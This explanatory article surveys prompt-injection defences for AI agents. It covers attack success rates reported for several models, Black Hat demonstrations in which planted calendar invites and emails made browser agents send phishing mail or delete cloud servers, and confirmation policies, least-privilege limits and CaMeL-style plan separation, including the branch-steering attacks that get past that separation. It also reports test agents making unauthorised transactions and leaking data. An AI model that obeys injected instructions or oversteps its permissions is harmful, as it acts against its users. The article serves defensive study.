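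Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques that had worked before and made 100 attempts in each test environment. VentureBeat gives the rates from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, where the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the rates for Claude Opus 5. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports Google's figures for Gemini 4 Carbon.

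| Model | Test, and who ran it | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, Anthropic | 100 per environment; rate per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, Anthropic | 1 | 17.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, Anthropic | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, Anthropic | not given | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% (setting not given) | not given |
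| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacks, OpenAI | rate per attack | 0.21% (setting not given) | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark, Gray Swan | 15 | not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Google | not given | 0% (setting not given) | not given |

Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. Against Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 17.8 per cent after one attempt to 78.6 per cent after 200. Even with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded more than half the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, about 25 would have made success nearly certain. The lower actual rate suggests that some tasks were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. An average hides this difference, and an attacker can look for the easy tasks.

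Anthropic's browser attack success rates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 appear to use different units. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, gives rates for Opus 4.6 of 80.41 per cent without safeguards and 7.43 per cent with them. These match 119 and 11 out of 148, so they appear to count the scenarios in which any attack worked. The 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 counts individual attacks, so the figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times as vulnerable as the model before it.

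On the comparable tests, newer models improved quickly. Attacks on Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, succeeded in 1 of the 148 browser scenarios, and in none with safeguards. In computer use, single attempts succeeded about 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 20 per cent against Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

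The zero result for Opus 5 depends on safeguards around the model. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), these safeguards check for injections in the material Claude reads and use a separate classifier to review risky actions before they run. The test had 129 scenarios, so a true rate of around 2 per cent could still have produced a zero by chance.

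OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks automatically, and also used GPT-Red's attacks in its internal tests. In those tests, 0.21 per cent of indirect injections succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77 per cent against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have become better at resisting injections in general, or mainly at resisting the kind GPT-Red writes. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, but it doesn't describe a similar check for the injection tests. The 8.5 per cent on Gray Swan's attacks is a useful second measurement because people outside OpenAI collected those attacks.

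### Competitions that included screens

Public competitions produce attacks that a developer's own staff might not think of. Dziemian and colleagues described a competition that included a few scenarios with screenshots, and Gray Swan's benchmark also covers agents that operate a graphical interface. The published success rates combine screen-based attacks with attacks on coding and tool use, so they don't show how often the screen-based ones succeeded.

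The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Attacks on some rival models had success rates of up to 92 per cent.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may be based on different attacks. In the comparison published with Opus 5, which used 1,130 attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0 per cent after 15 attempts. In OpenAI's comparison, which used 1,810 attacks, Sol's rate was 27.0 per cent. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent in the first comparison therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5 per cent in the second. Opus 5's rate was about a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, which suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra.

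The benchmarks also replay attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly against other models. Carbon got a perfect score against those attacks, but an attacker with access to Carbon can write new ones, and adaptive attacks have beaten many filters that did well on fixed tests. The security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on Carbon in another benchmark, *FrontierBreach*. It has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, so independent confirmation would help.

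SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that researchers have also attacked finished products. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants. Malicious calendar invitations, emails and social media posts made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails and made Gemini in Chrome delete a company's cloud servers. The instructions were in text, and the demonstrations came without success rates. They still show that a determined researcher can succeed even when a system card reports a low attack success rate.

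The table has no separate rates for images or audio. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately, and pays outside researchers for successful attacks. Its computer use tests probably include some instructions that the agent reads from pixels, but if a test mixes these with page text, readers can't tell which kind worked. OpenAI has a separate set of image tests for Astra, but they test for misuse by the user rather than prompt injection. They measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

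### Asking the user before acting

An agent can request approval before it sends a message, spends money or deletes something. This protects the user however the instruction arrived. Voxtral-Mini sometimes requested approval without being instructed to in the AudioHijack tests, but a developer can't rely on that.

OpenAI gives its agents a written policy that lists when to pause for confirmation. The table shows how much this policy helped in OpenAI's tests of realistic office work. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but no injected commands, so the results measure careless actions more than attacks.

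| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy had a large effect on Sol but a small one on Astra, which had already learned to act cautiously. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. Such a policy is also only text in the model's input, so a deceived model could ignore it or classify a harmful action as not needing approval.

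A check outside the main model is harder for injected instructions to manipulate. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a separate agent that reviews each action Gemini proposes and should require explicit confirmation before any action with a large effect. For some sensitive steps, Gemini hands control of the browser to the user. Google had offered a simpler version in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*, a service reviewed every step, and developers could choose which actions needed the user's approval.

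Asking users to confirm an action protects them only if the question shows what the action will do. If a deceived model writes the question, it may ask "Pay the electricity bill?" and leave out that the payment goes to an attacker's account. The software should instead show the recipient and amount taken directly from the proposed action. Developers also have to reserve these questions for actions that matter. Confirmation does not help when the harm is in the model's answer, such as a medical report that leaves out a tumour, because there is no action to confirm.

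### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that compares televisions doesn't need to read the user's email. If it has no access to the email, a malicious product photo can't make it leak any. OpenAI advises users to limit agents' access to services such as email and payments and to give them specific instructions, according to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI признава* (Dir.bg).

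AI browsers make this difficult because they use accounts the user has signed in to. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven of them in early 2026. In four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026). A browser could avoid this by opening a fresh session for each task and signing in only to the sites the task involves, though the user would have to approve more sign-ins.

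Some limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Google runs Gemini's browsing and code on isolated virtual machines, which protects the user's own computer. Fixed rules outside the model also restrict which web addresses it can open or send information to. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that Google also stopped Gemini's replies from loading images from outside addresses that year. This blocks the route by which GPT-4V leaked a conversation in 2023, even if the model follows the injected instruction. It doesn't prevent leaks through channels the agent is allowed to use, such as the user's own email account.

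### Planning before looking

A stricter design stops the model that chooses the actions from seeing any untrusted material. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total on a photographed invoice to their accountant. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program:

1. Read the total from the photo.
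2. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
3. Send the total to that address.

A second model, which has no tools, reads the photo and returns the total. If the photo also contains an order to forward the user's inbox, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the order never reaches the planner. The software also labels each value with its origin. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), security policies use these labels to permit or block tool calls. For example, a rule could block email to any address that came from a photo.

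*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the CaMeL defence was substantially more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with comparatively little loss of usefulness.

The protection has limits even when everything works. The photo can still supply a false total, and the program will send it. *CaMeLoT* also criticises CaMeL's policies for judging each call as it happens, because some rules concern a whole sequence of actions. More basically, the planner has to receive a request that an attacker hasn't altered. If an attacker talks over a user who is speaking into a microphone, the planner may take the attacker's words as part of the task, and the separation then protects a plan that includes them.

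### One malicious screenshot

Separating the planner from the data is harder for a computer-use agent, which normally looks at the screen to decide each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) proposes that the planner write the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. A perception model then looks at the screenshots while the software follows the plan.

Suppose a user asks for the latest version of a photo editor from its maker's website, where an attacker has bought an advertisement. The planner, which hasn't seen the page, writes a plan to open the site, close any cookie notice, click the download button and save the file. It also adds a branch to follow the link if the page has a message that the download has moved.

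| What the advertisement contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A perturbation that makes the model output a command to copy a private key | The software asked whether a cookie notice is visible and accepts only yes or no. It discards the command. |
| Readable text that tells the agent to email the user's files | No step in the plan sends email, so the order has no effect. |
| A fake notice that the download has moved | The perception model reports that the download has moved. The software follows the planned branch to the attacker's site. |
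| A copy of the real download button | The perception model may return the position of the wrong button, and the software clicks it. |

The first two attacks fail no matter how persuasive they are, which no filter can guarantee. The third is what the researchers call branch steering, in which the attacker chooses which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, without adding a step. The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI, which imitate routine notices, would work well for this. A rule that allows downloads only from the maker's own address would stop this attack, but it would also block legitimate downloads from makers who keep their files elsewhere.

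On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, so an agent that finished 70 tasks out of 100 without protection would finish at most about 40 with it. The planner can't foresee every error message or redesigned page, and the agent can't improvise when the screen shows something the plan doesn't cover. The design therefore suits routine jobs on familiar software better than open-ended browsing. Smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because a complete plan helps a weaker model stay on task.

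### Whether the flaw can be fixed

In a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traced prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. He concluded that the flaw may never go away completely and that defenders should work on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* notes that he calls a language model a "confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an old computer security term for a program with authority that lets someone without that authority misuse it.

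Others expect training to make the risk small enough to live with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the injection resistance of Google's Argon model "world class", although he criticises Google for choosing comparisons that favour Argon. He thinks developers are well on their way to solving everyday safety problems where a good solution exists. The falling rates from Anthropic and OpenAI support this view. Training also reduces usefulness far less than a fixed plan does, and it can protect against a false answer, which no limit on tools can do. Companies accept a comparable risk when they give email to staff who sometimes fall for phishing.

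The two sides are closer than this suggests. OpenAI, which relies heavily on training, said in December 2025 that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved and compared it to online scams. Google combines training with limits outside the model, and The Space Lab praises Opus 5 but still recommends restricted permissions and human approval. They still disagree about whether a developer may let a well-trained model act freely with sensitive accounts.

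The risk depends partly on scale. At Astra's internal rate of 0.21 per cent, an agent that met 1,000 independent attacks would have about an 88 per cent chance of obeying at least one (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88). Most users will never meet 1,000 attacks, but a popular assistant's users will collectively. They also share one model, so an attacker who finds a file that works can send it to all of them. People who receive the same phishing email, by contrast, don't all make the same mistake.

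If containment takes away close to half of an agent's ability, or makes it ask about every click, people will switch to a less restricted agent and the restrictions will protect nobody. A developer can reduce this conflict between security and usefulness by applying the strict limits only to payments, passwords and private files, and leaving the agent free to read and search. But an agent that reads freely can still bring back a false answer, and the user may act on it by making the payment themselves.
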